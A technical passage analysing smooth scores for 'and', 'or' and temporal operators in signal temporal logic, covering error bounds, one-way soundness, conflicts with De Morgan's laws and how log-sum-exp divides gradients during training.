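Under log-sum-exp, an "or" directly inside another "or" merges with it, because the outer exponential undoes the inner logarithm. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a program can therefore process the scores one at a time and get the same answer as it would from a single sum. *ScanSTL* (2026) uses this to evaluate "eventually" efficiently over many overlapping windows.

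The logarithm and exponential don't cancel between an "and" and an "or", because the exponents have opposite signs. Li and colleagues mistakenly cancel the inner logarithms in the soft score for "eventually reach the goal and always avoid the obstacle", which leaves one large soft minimum over all time steps. As printed, their formula scores a different rule, "be at the goal and clear of the obstacle the whole time".

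Combining scores one at a time with a weighted mean generally gives a different result from taking one weighted mean over all of them. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the step-by-step method, which an earlier version of their library used, gives a very poor approximation. A weighted mean of two scores can be up to 0.28/p below the higher one, and a running calculation over 100 scores repeats that step 99 times. If each new score is below the running result by the amount that causes the largest drop, the final result is about 28/p below the highest score. A single weighted mean over all 100 scores is at most 2.6/p below it.

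### Choosing p for a target error

To guarantee an error of at most ε, set

p ≥ (Σ log n_level)/ε.

For the goal rule, this formula gives a p of about 152 for an error of 0.05. If both levels use log-sum-exp, the two-sided bound lowers that p to 93.

Takayama and colleagues use a similar formula but apply it to one connective at a time. They choose p ≥ (log n)/ε so that each log-mean-exp "or" has an error of at most ε, and conclude that the whole score is also within ε. That is correct only if no "or" contains another. If an "or" contains an "and" that contains a second "or", the two errors add, so each "or" can have an error of at most ε/2. Their theorem still holds, because it claims only that some large enough p exists.

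Levels that stay exact add nothing to the error. For "until", *ScanSTL* smooths only the outer maximum and leaves the minimums inside it exact. If the sharpness differs between levels, the bound becomes Σ (log n_level)/p_level. Welikala and colleagues recommend using different sharpness values when parts of a rule have scores on different scales, such as metres in one clause and metres per second in another.

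They also calculated the width of the error band for four simulated navigation tasks. In the first, with log-sum-exp throughout, the width fell from 8.594 at p = 1 to 2.878 at p = 3 and 0.973 at p = 9. Subtracting 0.02 for the assumed sensor noise leaves 8.57/p in each case, to within rounding, which matches the theory. Even the narrowest band is wide compared with the scores. At p = 3, the solutions they found had an average soft score of −0.739 and an average exact score of 0.182, so on average they were a modest success by the exact score but a clear failure by the soft one.

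Sampling the same motion more often widens the soft score's error band. A robot's position barely changes between neighbouring steps, so the worst steps in a window tend to have nearly equal scores, and log-sum-exp is least accurate on near-ties. Recording ten times as often multiplies the number of clauses at each time level by ten and adds as much as (log 10)/p to the error per level, or 0.23 at p = 10. A sharpness tuned at one sampling rate may therefore be too low at a higher one.

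Two formulas with the same p can have very different errors, so a fair comparison sets the error first and works out p for each formula. Damera and colleagues compare connectives this way, as does *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026).

### Close values with different signs

The bound depends on the shape of the rule and on p, but not on the input, so the soft score converges uniformly to the exact one. For any ε, a single value of p brings the soft score within ε of the exact score on every input, including those not in the training data.

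Agreement on the sign is harder to guarantee. If the exact score is s, an error smaller than |s| can't change its sign, so the soft score has the right sign once

p > (Σ log n_level)/|s|.

The required p depends on s, and it grows without limit as s approaches 0. At p = 10, the goal rule can go wrong in both directions:

- Suppose the robot visits the goal exactly once every 20 steps, by a margin of 0.3 each time, and is far away in between. Every window then contains one good step, so the rule holds with an exact score of 0.3. But all 100 windows tie, and the soft "and" subtracts 0.46, giving about −0.16.
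- Suppose the robot is well inside the goal region except for one stretch of 20 steps, when it misses by 0.2. One window lies entirely within that stretch, so the rule fails with an exact score of −0.2. The 20 misses tie, and the soft "or" adds 0.30, giving about 0.10.

A p of 16 would correct both signs, but for every p, some inputs with smaller margins still get the wrong sign. For example, if both clauses of an "and" score (log 2)/(2p), the exact score is positive, but log-sum-exp subtracts (log 2)/p and returns −(log 2)/(2p). Such inputs are hard to rule out for a neural network because its outputs usually change continuously with the image. Gradually morphing an image that satisfies a rule into one that breaks it therefore produces scores arbitrarily close to 0.

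In *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025) prove a lower limit on the error of the log-sum-exp "and", which is above 0 whenever there are at least two clauses. If the lowest clause scores exactly 0, the rule counts as satisfied, but its soft score is negative at every finite p, however large.

Welikala and colleagues call the log-sum-exp score "asymptotically sound" and "asymptotically complete", meaning that its sign becomes reliable as p goes to infinity. A finite p is enough for any one signal with a nonzero exact score, and for any finite test set of such signals, where p has to exceed Σ log n_level divided by the smallest |s| in the set. No finite p works for all signals at once. The exact score takes no more computation than the soft one, so anyone who only wants to check whether an output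 satisfies the rule can use the exact score.

### The best soft solution is usually not the best exact one

Training looks for the weights with the best score, so it matters whether smoothing changes which weights score best. This can happen even when the error in the score is small, because the error varies with the weights and can change the slope of the score near its maximum.

Suppose a rule has two clauses, which score θ and 2 − 3θ, where θ is a single adjustable number. The first score rises with θ and the second falls, so their minimum is highest where they cross. Setting θ = 2 − 3θ gives θ = 0.5 and an exact score of 0.5.

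Log-sum-exp instead maximises

−(1/p) log( exp(−pθ) + exp(−p(2 − 3θ)) ),

which means minimising the sum inside the logarithm. Its derivative is 0 where

exp(−pθ) = 3·exp(−p(2 − 3θ)).

Taking logarithms gives −pθ = log 3 − 2p + 3pθ, and therefore

θ = 0.5 − (log 3)/(4p).

At p = 10, the soft score is best at θ ≈ 0.473, below the point θ = 0.5 where the two clauses tie. At the tie, both clauses get equal weight, but the second changes three times as fast as the first, so lowering θ slightly helps the second three times as much as it hurts the first. The soft score keeps improving as θ falls until the first clause has three times the weight of the second.

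| p | Best θ for the soft score | Exact score there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.473 | 0.473 |
| 100 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Exact minimum | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A small shift in the optimum can be enough to break a rule. If we subtract 0.48 from both clauses, they score θ − 0.48 and 1.52 − 3θ, and neither the exact optimum nor the soft one moves. The exact optimum is still θ = 0.5, where the score is now 0.02 and the rule is satisfied. The soft optimum at p = 10 is still about 0.473, where the first clause fails, so minimising the soft loss perfectly would violate the rule.

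The example above contradicts a claim by Li and colleagues, who say that "the optimal points remain invariant" under smoothing and that the best policy is therefore unchanged. Their lemma makes the slightly weaker claim that beyond some finite sharpness B, every maximiser of the exact score also maximises the soft one. In the example, the soft optimum differs from 0.5 at every finite p, so no such B exists.

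They sketch a proof only for a plain maximum of several functions and say that the general case follows, but the result fails even for a plain maximum. Let θ range from −0.5 to 0.5, and take the maximum of −θ² and θ − 1. The exact optimum is at θ = 0, where the first function peaks. The second function is still rising there, so the soft maximum has a slope of exp(−p)/(1 + exp(−p)) at that point. This slope is tiny but never 0, so the soft optimum is always slightly to the right of the exact one. At best, the sketch shows that the exact optimum has a higher soft score than any other given point once p is large enough for that point. Points closer to the optimum need a larger p, so no single value of p works for all of them.

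The lemma does hold for a finite list of candidates with a single best one. If that candidate's exact score leads the rest by at least g, the soft score also ranks it first once p > (Σ log n_level)/g. When candidates tie for best, the soft score can exclude some of the exact optima at every p. For example, clause scores of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) have the same minimum, but log-sum-exp scores the second pair higher at every p.

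### When the soft optimum approaches the exact one

Although the optimum moves, its exact score can't fall far short of the best. Let U be the most by which the soft score can exceed the exact one, and D the most by which it can fall below. Let θ_soft maximise the soft score and θ_exact the exact one. Then

exact(θ_soft) ≥ soft(θ_soft) − U ≥ soft(θ_exact) − U ≥ exact(θ_exact) − D − U.

When every level uses log-sum-exp, D + U is the full band width, (Σ log n_level)/p. For the two-clause example at p = 10, this allows a loss of up to 0.069, and the actual loss is 0.027.

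The guarantee also applies to the training objective, which adds λ times the worst rule loss near each data point to an ordinary prediction loss. Taking the worst case and averaging over the data don't enlarge errors either. The weights that minimise the soft objective therefore bring the exact objective within λ(Σ log n_level)/p of its minimum. This assumes that the optimiser finds the best weights and the search finds the worst input, neither of which is certain in practice.

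Showing that the soft optima are close to the exact ones takes more assumptions than showing that their scores are close. If θ ranges over a closed and bounded set and the exact score is continuous, the soft optima get arbitrarily close to the set of exact optima as p grows. If there is only one exact optimum, they converge to it. Network weights are usually unbounded, and a network can often widen its margin indefinitely by scaling up its outputs. In that case there may be no best weights to converge to, but the comparison of scores still holds for any near-optimal weights.

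Experiments are consistent with this, although other factors also affect the scores. In the first navigation task of Welikala and colleagues, the average exact score of the log-sum-exp solutions rose from −1.213 at p = 1 to 0.182 at p = 3 and 0.416 at p = 9. In the third task it peaked at 0.602 with p = 5, then fell to 0.590. Their solver finds only local optima and also penalises control effort, so smoothing may not explain all of these differences. Li and colleagues likewise found that a simulated vehicle reached higher exact scores at larger p, with diminishing gains. Takayama and colleagues reached an average exact score of 0.440 using log-sum-exp at p = 10 on a 50-step task where the best possible score was 0.500. Restarting from such solutions with log-mean-exp at p = 1,000 raised the score, sometimes to 0.500.

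A narrower error band doesn't guarantee a better solution. Welikala and colleagues also tried a weighted-mean "and" with a log-sum-exp "or". In the first task at p = 3, this combination had a wider band than log-sum-exp (3.99 against 2.88), but its solutions had a higher average exact score (0.401 against 0.182). Part of a formula's error can be a constant offset, which doesn't change the optimum. For a single connective, log-sum-exp and log-mean-exp differ only by such an offset, so they always have the same best solution, even when their scores have opposite signs.

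Some problems allow an exact answer without smoothing. Han and colleagues maximise an extra variable, δ, subject to constraints. In the two-clause example, the constraints are θ ≥ δ and 2 − 3θ ≥ δ, and the solution is exactly θ = 0.5. For an "or", they add non-negative weights that sum to 1 and require the weighted average of the scores to be at least δ. The best choice of weights puts all the weight on the highest score. If the comparisons are smooth, so are all the constraints, and the best achievable score is the same as in the original problem. The number of extra variables grows in proportion to the size of the rule, and a solver can still stop at a local optimum. The method suits planning a single trajectory better than training a network, where every training image would need its own variables and constraints.

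## When a positive soft score proves the rule holds

With log-sum-exp for both "and" and "or", the soft score can have the wrong sign in either direction. For example, with p = 10, if the die network returns y1 = y6 = −0.05, it predicts neither face, and the clause "face 1 or face 6" fails with an exact score of −0.05. The soft "or" adds (log 2)/10, or about 0.069, so the violated clause gets a positive score of about 0.019. An "and" of 1,000 clauses that each score 0.5 is satisfied, but the soft "and" subtracts (log 1000)/10, or about 0.691, and returns about −0.19.

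The first error, where a violated rule passes the test, is more dangerous than the second, where training wastes effort on a rule that already holds. One-way soundness rules out the first error, because the rule holds whenever the soft score is at least 0. This guarantee covers only the input that produced the score. Proving the rule for every image in a neighbourhood requires a verifier.

Papers use "sound" in two senses. In *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020), it means the one-way property. Varnai and Dimarogonas use it to mean that the score is at least 0 if and only if the rule holds, which this report calls two-way soundness.

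### Making every error point downwards

The remedy is to choose a soft "and" that never exceeds the minimum and a soft "or" that never exceeds the maximum. To see that this also works for nested rules, suppose that each clause has an exact score s_i and a soft score s̃_i that is no higher. Then

soft "and"(s̃) ≤ min(s̃) ≤ min(s).

The argument works when a soft connective never gives a higher score than its exact version. For "and", the soft minimum of the parts' soft scores is then at most their true minimum. That is at most the minimum of the parts' exact scores, provided no part's soft score is above its exact score, because lowering some numbers can't raise their minimum. The same two steps work for "or" with the maximum. Comparisons have no smoothing error, so their soft and exact scores are equal, and applying the steps to each connective from the innermost outwards shows that the whole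 rule's soft score is at most its exact score. If the soft score is at least 0, so is the exact score, and the rule holds.

The argument also applies to margins. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* notes that a soft score of at least δ implies an exact score of at least δ. The argument holds even if the soft connectives don't always rise when a clause improves. A softmax-weighted "or", for example, can fall when a very low score rises, because that score gets more weight in the average.

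The argument fails only for negation. If s̃ ≤ s, then −s̃ ≥ −s, so negating an underestimate gives an overestimate. For example, suppose the rule is "not (face 1 and face 6)" and y1 = y6 = 0.05. The network predicts both faces, so the rule fails with an exact score of −0.05. At p = 10, the log-sum-exp "and" returns −0.019, which underestimates the exact value of 0.05. Negating it gives the failed rule a soft score of +0.019.

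The rule therefore needs rewriting before anyone turns it into a score, so that "not" applies only to comparisons:

- "not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)"
- "not (A or B)" becomes "(not A) and (not B)"
- "not (not A)" becomes "A"
- "if A then B" becomes "(not A) or B", because it contains a hidden negation

Negating a comparison turns a − b into b − a, which is still exact. A rule rewritten so that negation applies only to comparisons is in negation normal form. Gilpin and colleagues call this "disjunctive normal form", which usually means an "or" of "and"s and can be exponentially longer than the original rule. The form they use grows only in proportion to the rule's length, as they correctly say.

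Rules about time need the same treatment. "Not always A" becomes "eventually not A", and "not eventually A" becomes "always not A". "A until B" fails if, at every step in the window, either B fails or A has failed by then. Its negation is therefore an "and" over the steps, with an "or" inside each. Gilpin and colleagues introduce a "release" operator for this negation, but their printed formula is an "or" over steps with "and"s inside. This is another "until", so anyone implementing their method should derive the negation themselves.

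### Pairs that work

Gilpin and colleagues use log-sum-exp for "and" and the softmax-weighted mean for "or". Neither exceeds the exact minimum or maximum it replaces, so a positive soft score proves that a signal satisfies the rule, whatever the two sharpness settings. In the first example above, the weighted mean of −0.05 and −0.05 is −0.05, which is correct. The second example doesn't change, because it involves only "and". Its sign is correct only when p is above (log 1000)/0.5, or about 13.8.

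They also prove that, for any signal and any ε, the soft score comes within ε of the exact one once both sharpness values are large enough. Their error bound for the weighted "or" is looser than necessary because it depends on the gap between the two highest scores, and when those tie, it stops shrinking as p grows. For scores of 1, 1 and 0, the bound is 0.67 for every p, although the actual error at p = 10 is about 0.00002. For any given number of clauses, the error of the weighted "or" is at most a constant divided by p. One large enough p therefore works for all signals at a given ε, which makes the limit result stronger than they state.

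In their simulation, a robot had to avoid an obstacle, visit a target and reach a goal within 11 time steps. With sharpness p = 1, their measure produced plans with an average exact score of 0.174, compared with −0.120 for log-sum-exp as both "and" and "or". At that sharpness, a log-sum-exp "or" over 11 steps can be too high by 2.4, so a plan can get a positive score without reaching the target or the goal. Their measure never gives a positive score to a plan that breaks the rule, but at low sharpness its scores can be too low to identify plans that work. This happened in a different scenario, where the robot had to pass through a narrow tunnel, so they used p = 10 there.

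Takayama and colleagues get the same guarantee by keeping "and" exact and using log-mean-exp for "or". They reverse the sign of the score, so 0 or below counts as satisfied, "and" is the maximum and "or" is the minimum. Their soft minimum, mellowmin, is never below the true minimum, so with the sign changed back, the soft "or" is never above the exact one. They prove that one-way soundness holds for every positive p and that the soft score converges to the exact score as p grows.

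A numerical solver also adds a small error. To help the search, the paper's method lets the plan violate each "or" constraint slightly, by up to 0.00001 at the end of the search. The paper shows that the guarantee still holds if the required score rises by that tolerance times the number of "or" constraints. One of its planning problems had 81 such constraints, so the required score would rise by about 0.0008.

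Two papers from 2026 build an "or" that errs downward in other ways. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* subtracts (log 2)/p from the log-sum-exp of two clauses, which gives log-mean-exp. Its proof treats negation as exact, which is correct only if the negated part contains no soft connectives. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* instead uses the pair with a quadratic penalty, known as sparsemax, whose error doesn't grow with log n. With the penalty γ set to 0.1, the "and" of 1,000 clauses at 0.5 scores 0.45, so the second example also comes out right. Sparsemax also saves computation by giving many clauses a weight of exactly 0. On a task with two robot arms sharing a workspace, the solver ran up to 27 times faster than with a sound log-sum-exp pair.

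Welikala and colleagues classify the four ways of combining log-sum-exp with the weighted mean. The table adds the exact pair and the two pairs that use log-mean-exp for "or". The last column shows whether each pair satisfies De Morgan's laws, which require that negating the clauses, applying "and", and then negating the result gives "or".

| "And" | "Or" | A score of 0 or above proves the rule holds | A negative score proves it fails | De Morgan's laws hold |
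|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp | no | no | yes |
| Weighted mean | Weighted mean | no | no | yes |
| Log-sum-exp | Weighted mean | yes | no | no |
| Log-sum-exp | Log-mean-exp | yes | no | no |
| Exact | Log-mean-exp | yes | no | no |
| Weighted mean | Log-sum-exp | no | yes | no |
| Exact | Exact | yes | yes | yes |

Combining a weighted-mean "and" with a log-sum-exp "or" can only overestimate the exact score, so a negative result proves a violation. Welikala and colleagues recommend this pair for falsification, the search for an input that breaks the rule. Computing a second score that can only underestimate gives both upper and lower bounds on the exact score.

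### The conflict with De Morgan's laws

No soft pair in the table has a "yes" in both the first and last columns, and a short proof explains why. Suppose both connectives err downwards and "or" is the negated "and" of the negated clauses. Because the soft "and" never exceeds the minimum,

soft "or"(s) = −soft "and"(−s) ≥ −min(−s) = max(s).

But the soft "or" also never exceeds the maximum, so the two are equal. The same argument with "and" and "or" swapped shows that the soft "and" equals the minimum. A pair of soft operators that never exceed the true minimum and maximum can therefore satisfy De Morgan's laws only if both are exact.

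Library code often defines one connective in terms of the other, since this halves the work. *ScanSTL* does this with log-sum-exp, so its soft score can be positive even when the rule is violated.

Giving up the laws matters less if the program always rewrites rules into negation normal form first, because "not (A and B)" and "(not A) or (not B)" then become the same formula and get the same score. A rule and its negation can still both score below 0. At p = 10, the design of Gilpin and colleagues scores "A and B" at −0.019 when both parts score 0.05, and scores its negation at −0.05. Two negative scores don't establish whether the rule holds, whereas a positive score for either formula would.

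The proof above rules out only pairs that stay below the exact score, but a soft score can overestimate satisfied rules and still meet the one-way requirement. However, a pair that obeys De Morgan's laws can't be sound in only one direction. Suppose all the clauses of an "and" are positive. Their negations are all negative, so the "or" of those negations fails, and a sound soft "or" must give it a negative score. By De Morgan's laws, the soft "and" is minus that score, so it is positive. The soft score therefore also has the right sign for satisfied rules, leaving aside scores of exactly 0.

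### Why a smooth score can't have everything

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no "and" can be smooth, idempotent and two-way sound (getting the sign right in both directions) at once. They prove this by examining two clauses near the point where both score 0. They also prove a separate impossibility that involves associativity.

1. Fix the second clause at some positive score t. When the first clause crosses 0, the rule changes from violated to satisfied, so a two-way sound score must change sign. If the score is continuous, it must be exactly 0 when the clauses score 0 and t.
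2. This is true for every positive t, however small. Starting from (0, 0) and raising only the second clause therefore leaves the score at 0, so its slope in that direction is 0. By the same reasoning, its slope for the first clause is also 0.
3. If the score is smooth at (0, 0), its slopes determine its first-order change in every direction. Raising both clauses to a small ε then changes the score by 0·ε + 0·ε, apart from terms that shrink faster than ε.
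4. Idempotence requires a score of ε for two clauses that both score ε, which is a contradiction.

The proof also shows that any smooth "and" that is sound in both directions must be flat where both clauses score 0, so training receives almost no signal when both scores are close to the threshold.

The known designs each give up at least one of the three properties.

| "And" | Two-way sound | Idempotent | Smooth |
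|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | yes | yes | no |
| Log-sum-exp | no | no | yes |
| Log-mean-exp or weighted mean | no | yes | yes |
| Generalised-mean "and" | yes | no | yes |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas's "and" | yes | yes | not at some ties |
| Sparse softmax | yes, except at exactly 0 | yes | no |

Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, give up idempotence. For n equally weighted clauses, their "and" is

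(ε^n + Π max(s_i, 0)²)^(1/(2n)) − (ε^q + (1/n) Σ min(s_i, 0)^(2q))^(1/(2q)),

where Π multiplies over the clauses, ε is a small positive number and q is a positive integer. If every clause is positive, the first term is larger than √ε and the second is exactly √ε, so the result is positive. If any clause is negative, the product is 0, the first term falls to √ε and the second rises above it. The sign is therefore always right, and the gradient is continuous everywhere. They define "or" by negation, so De Morgan's laws hold as well, and negations don't need to be pushed down to the comparisons.

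The size of this score is much less informative than its sign. With ε = 0.01, two clauses at 0.1 score about 0.019, and two at 0.01 score only 0.0000025, which shows the flatness the proof predicts. Clauses at 1 and 4 score 1.9, nearly twice their minimum, so the score isn't a safety margin. Uzun and colleagues used the measure to plan quadrotor flights and rocket landings, where a solver needs smooth constraints and the sign decides whether a plan is acceptable. *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a simplified version for rules over continuous time. This version keeps the roots because replacing them with plain sums and products, which would give the score the same sign, can make the numerical problem badly scaled.

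Varnai and Dimarogonas keep two-way soundness and idempotence, and require smoothness only where a single clause is lowest. Their "and" is a weighted average that measures each clause's gap from the lowest score as a fraction of that score. A gap of 0.1 is a tenth of the lowest score when that score is 1, but ten times the lowest score when it is 0.01. As the lowest score approaches 0, the connective gets closer to the true minimum, which keeps its sign correct. When the lowest score is negative, they first replace every clause's score with a negative value, so a high-scoring clause can't pull the average above 0.

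Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification*, sharpen the weighted mean in a similar way. Their network learns a readable rule that sorts time series into two classes, and the sign of the score gives the predicted class. If smoothing flips the sign, the network predicts a different class from the one its rule gives. Their "sparse softmax", which is unrelated to sparsemax, divides all the scores by the absolute value of the highest one before computing the weights.

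Their example uses the signal 2, 1.1, 1, 0, −1 and the rule "at some step from 1 to 4, the signal exceeds 1", counting steps from 0. Subtracting 1 gives scores of 1, 0.1, 0, −1 and −2, but the first falls outside the window. The exact "or" of the other four is 0.1, so the rule holds. The ordinary weighted mean at p = 1 is −0.202 because the two negative scores pull it below zero. Sparse softmax divides the four scores by 0.1 to get 1, 0, −10 and −20. The weights are 0.73, 0.27 and almost nothing for the rest, and the weighted average of the original scores is 0.073.

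In this example, sparse softmax amounts to a weighted mean with p = 10 instead of 1. In general, its sharpness p is a constant u divided by the size of the highest score. Li, Cai and colleagues prove that the sign is right if u·e^u > (n − 1)/e for n clauses. The weighted mean's largest error is E/p, where E·e^E = (n − 1)/e, so the condition means that u exceeds E. The error is then always smaller than the size of the highest score. For 100 clauses, u must be above 2.63.

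They overlook scores of exactly 0 in their proof, where the division is impossible and the formula divides by 1 instead. With u = 1, an "or" of 0.01 and −1 scores 0.01, but an "or" of 0 and −1 scores −0.27. In the convention used here, this causes a false alarm but never a false approval. Sparse softmax is also not differentiable everywhere, and by Varnai and Dimarogonas's result, no repair could fix this while keeping the other two properties.

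### What a proof assistant checked

In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) developed a library that scores rules about signals, and generated its code directly from definitions in the proof assistant Isabelle. They describe it as formally verified, with proofs that it is sound and that its gradients are correct. The two proofs cover different values of the smoothing parameter γ, which is 1/p.

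The soundness theorem states that the rule holds if the limit of the soft score as γ goes to 0 is positive, and fails if that limit is negative. The gradient theorem states that the code computes the true derivative of the soft score when γ > 0. Training uses a positive γ, so its gradients are correct, but neither theorem connects the sign of the soft score at that γ to whether the rule holds.

No such theorem could hold for this library, because it uses log-sum-exp for both connectives and obtains one from the other by negation. At γ = 0.1, its "or" of two false clauses, each at −0.05, gives a score of +0.019, as in the opening example. The proof still rules out many programming mistakes, especially in the handling of irregularly timed samples, which is the library's main advance.

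The soundness theorem also doesn't cover limits of exactly 0, and the limit is 0 for some plainly violated rules. To check whether a sample is inside the time window, the library includes the time until the window opens as an extra score. For an "always" rule that starts immediately, this extra score is 0 at the first sample. If the signal violates the rule there by 1, the printed formula gives max(0, −1) = 0, so the score doesn't show the violation.

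An earlier formalisation, *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024), used the proof assistant Coq to prove soundness for a fragment of signal temporal logic. According to the paper, this was the first soundness proof for any fragment of that logic.

### Demanding a margin instead

An existing loss that uses log-sum-exp throughout can still give a guarantee if the threshold is raised above zero. If the soft score can exceed the exact score by at most U, a soft score of at least U proves that the rule holds. For log-sum-exp, U is the sum of (log n)/p over the "or" levels. In the opening example, U is 0.069, so the misleading score of 0.019 falls below the threshold.

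However, some satisfied rules fail the stricter test. If the soft score can also fall below the exact score by as much as D, a rule is certain to pass only if its exact score is at least D + U. For the rule "at each of 100 steps, the robot reaches the goal within the next 20", D + U is 7.60/p.

| p | Soft score to demand | Exact score that is certain to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
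| 100 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Log-mean-exp subtracts (log n)/p at each "or" instead of applying one correction to the whole rule. Subtracting a constant from every branch of a connective lowers its output by the same constant. So when all branches of a rule have the same shape, requiring a score of at least 0 with log-mean-exp for "or" is the same test as requiring at least U with log-sum-exp. When the branches differ, log-mean-exp is less strict. Suppose a robot must always avoid an obstacle and eventually reach a goal within 1,000 steps. At p = 10, U is 0.69. Requiring a score of at least U applies that margin to the whole rule, including the obstacle part, which contains no "or". Log-mean-exp subtracts 0.69 only from the goal part.

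The design of Gilpin and colleagues is even less strict, because the weighted mean always lies between log-mean-exp and the maximum. At the same p, every rule that passes either of the other two tests also passes this one, and sometimes more rules do. For the goal rule at p = 10, the soft score can fall short of the exact score by at most 0.61 instead of 0.76.

For a trained network and a single input, the exact score is enough to determine whether the rule holds. One-way soundness is useful when the soft score itself must guarantee that the rule holds, for example as a constraint in a solver that needs gradients.

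## What gradients the soft connectives send

Plain gradient descent uses the slope of the loss but not its value, so the constant offset between log-sum-exp and log-mean-exp makes no difference to training when a rule has a single connective. The softmax-weighted mean is often closer to the exact score than either of them, but its slope can have the wrong sign.

### How log-sum-exp divides the gradient

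Write the soft "and" as −(1/p) log Z, where Z = Σ exp(−p·s_j). When s_i rises, Z changes at the rate −p·exp(−p·s_i), and log Z changes at that rate divided by Z. Multiplying by −1/p cancels the −p and leaves

∂(soft "and")/∂s_i = exp(−p·s_i) / Σ exp(−p·s_j) = w_i.

The weighted mean uses these same weights. They are all positive and sum to 1, and the worst clause has the largest weight. For "or", the exponents have no minus signs, so the best alternative has the largest weight.

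The ratio of two weights is exp(−p·d), where d is the gap between the two scores. The table gives the weights for three clauses.

| p | Worst clause | Clause 0.1 better | Clause 1 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.398 | 0.162 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.00003 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

In a nested rule, the chain rule multiplies the weights along the path from the outermost connective down to a comparison. Welikala and colleagues write out these products for every operator of signal temporal logic, as a faster and more accurate replacement for finite differences. Finite differences estimate a slope by changing an input slightly and recomputing the score. Automatic differentiation applies the same chain rule and is exact up to rounding, although the paper classes it as a numerical estimate too.

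Early in training, the die network predicted all six faces and violated all three "not both" clauses. Training has to push outputs down to satisfy the rule. With log-sum-exp for both connectives, the push divides as follows.

| Output | Exact score | p = 10 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y6 = 3.0 | 100% | 73.2% | 37.9% |
| y5 = 2.9 | 0 | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| y2 = 3.5 | 0 | 0.07% | 14.7% |
| y1 = 4.0 | 0 | 0.003% | 14.0% |
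| y4 = 1.0 | 0 | under 0.000001% | 4.6% |
| y3 = 1.8 | 0 | under 0.000001% | 2.1% |

At p = 10, the soft score trains two outputs, while the exact score trains only one. This stops the gradient from jumping between the two worst clauses, but the third clause, which also fails, gets almost no gradient until the other two have improved to about its level.

When connectives are nested, log-mean-exp can divide the gradient differently from log-sum-exp. Its "or" over n alternatives is (log n)/p lower, so an outer "and" multiplies the weight of that "or", relative to the other parts, by exactly n. In the rule "always avoid the obstacle and eventually reach the goal within 1,000 steps", switching the "or" to log-mean-exp multiplies the weight of the goal part, relative to the obstacle part, by 1,000.

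### Positive, but often negligible

Flinkow and colleagues prove that every derivative of log-sum-exp is strictly positive at finite scores, but these derivatives can be very small. The paper lists "non-vanishing gradients" among the advantages of log-sum-exp, and its conclusion that each part of a rule still affects the optimisation, however thoroughly the others dominate it, is too strong. With two clauses 1 apart at p = 10, the better clause has a weight of about 0.00005. If the clauses depend on separate outputs, the better clause takes some 22,000 steps to move as far as the worse one moves in one step. At p = 5, a gap of 3 between clause scores, which is not unusual for raw network outputs, gives a weight of about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

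Single precision keeps about seven digits, so when two clauses send gradients to the same network weight, the smaller one is lost in the addition once p·d passes about 17. The exponential rounds to 0 when p·d reaches about 104, or about 87 on hardware that replaces the very smallest numbers with 0.

The clause weights sum to 1 whether the rule fails badly or holds with a wide margin, since raising every clause by the same amount leaves the gaps between them unchanged. This helps when the search for bad inputs starts from an image that satisfies the rule. Flinkow and colleagues also say that gradients should shrink as a constraint becomes satisfied, and present log-sum-exp as achieving this. However, log-sum-exp only shrinks a clause's gradient relative to those of the other clauses. The rule as a whole keeps its full weight, so images in a batch that satisfy it comfortably count as much as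 those that break it.

Their rule for classification, that the true class must score at least as high as every class, is an exception. As written, the rule also compares the true class with itself, and that clause always scores 0. It takes a share of the weight but passes on no gradient. Suppose there are ten classes and the true class scores 2 higher than each of the others. At p = 5, the constant clause has a weight of 0.9996, and the other nine share 0.0004. The gradient therefore fades as the rule becomes satisfied, as it does in cross-entropy. Deleting the constant clause would change the training considerably.

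### Crowds of similar clauses

Each clause gets its own share of the gradient, so k copies of a clause get k shares. If k near-copies each score d higher than the worst clause, their combined share is larger than the worst clause's whenever k·exp(−p·d) > 1, which is equivalent to d < (log k)/p.

Suppose a robot goes deep into a forbidden zone for one time step and grazes another zone for 50 steps, each scoring 0.1 better than the deep violation. At p = 10, the deep violation gets 5% of the gradient and the 50 milder ones share the rest. At p = 100, the deep violation gets 99.8%. Sampling the motion more often adds more copies of the mild scores, which shifts the gradient further towards long, mild violations.

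Code can duplicate a score unintentionally. In the recursion that Leung and colleagues describe for "eventually" over a whole signal, the running maximum starts from the final score, and the first update compares it with the final score again. This doesn't change a true maximum, but log-sum-exp counts the last time step twice.

Crowding helps when the single worst clause is an outlier, like the raven covered in red paint, but hurts when that clause matters. Badreddine and colleagues saw the harmful case when training a network to label objects in photographs and decide which are parts of others. Only 5% of the training data had labels. Three rules expressed those labels, and 57 expressed general facts, such as that a cap belongs to a bottle. When a very soft minimum combined the rules, training satisfied the 57 and treated the three as outliers. The network put almost everything into classes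 that few rules mention, and its accuracy on 59 object types was 1.9%, about what guessing would give. A sharper minimum raised it to 34.5%.

Badreddine and colleagues average over objects in "for all" instead of summing, which keeps a rule's total weight in the gradient from growing with the number of objects it covers. In their clustering task, summing would give a total weight of 801 to the rule about samples, 5 to the rule about clusters, and about 80,000 to the rule about pairs of nearby samples. Averaging makes each total 1. A log-sum-exp "and" does the same without averaging, since its weights always sum to 1.

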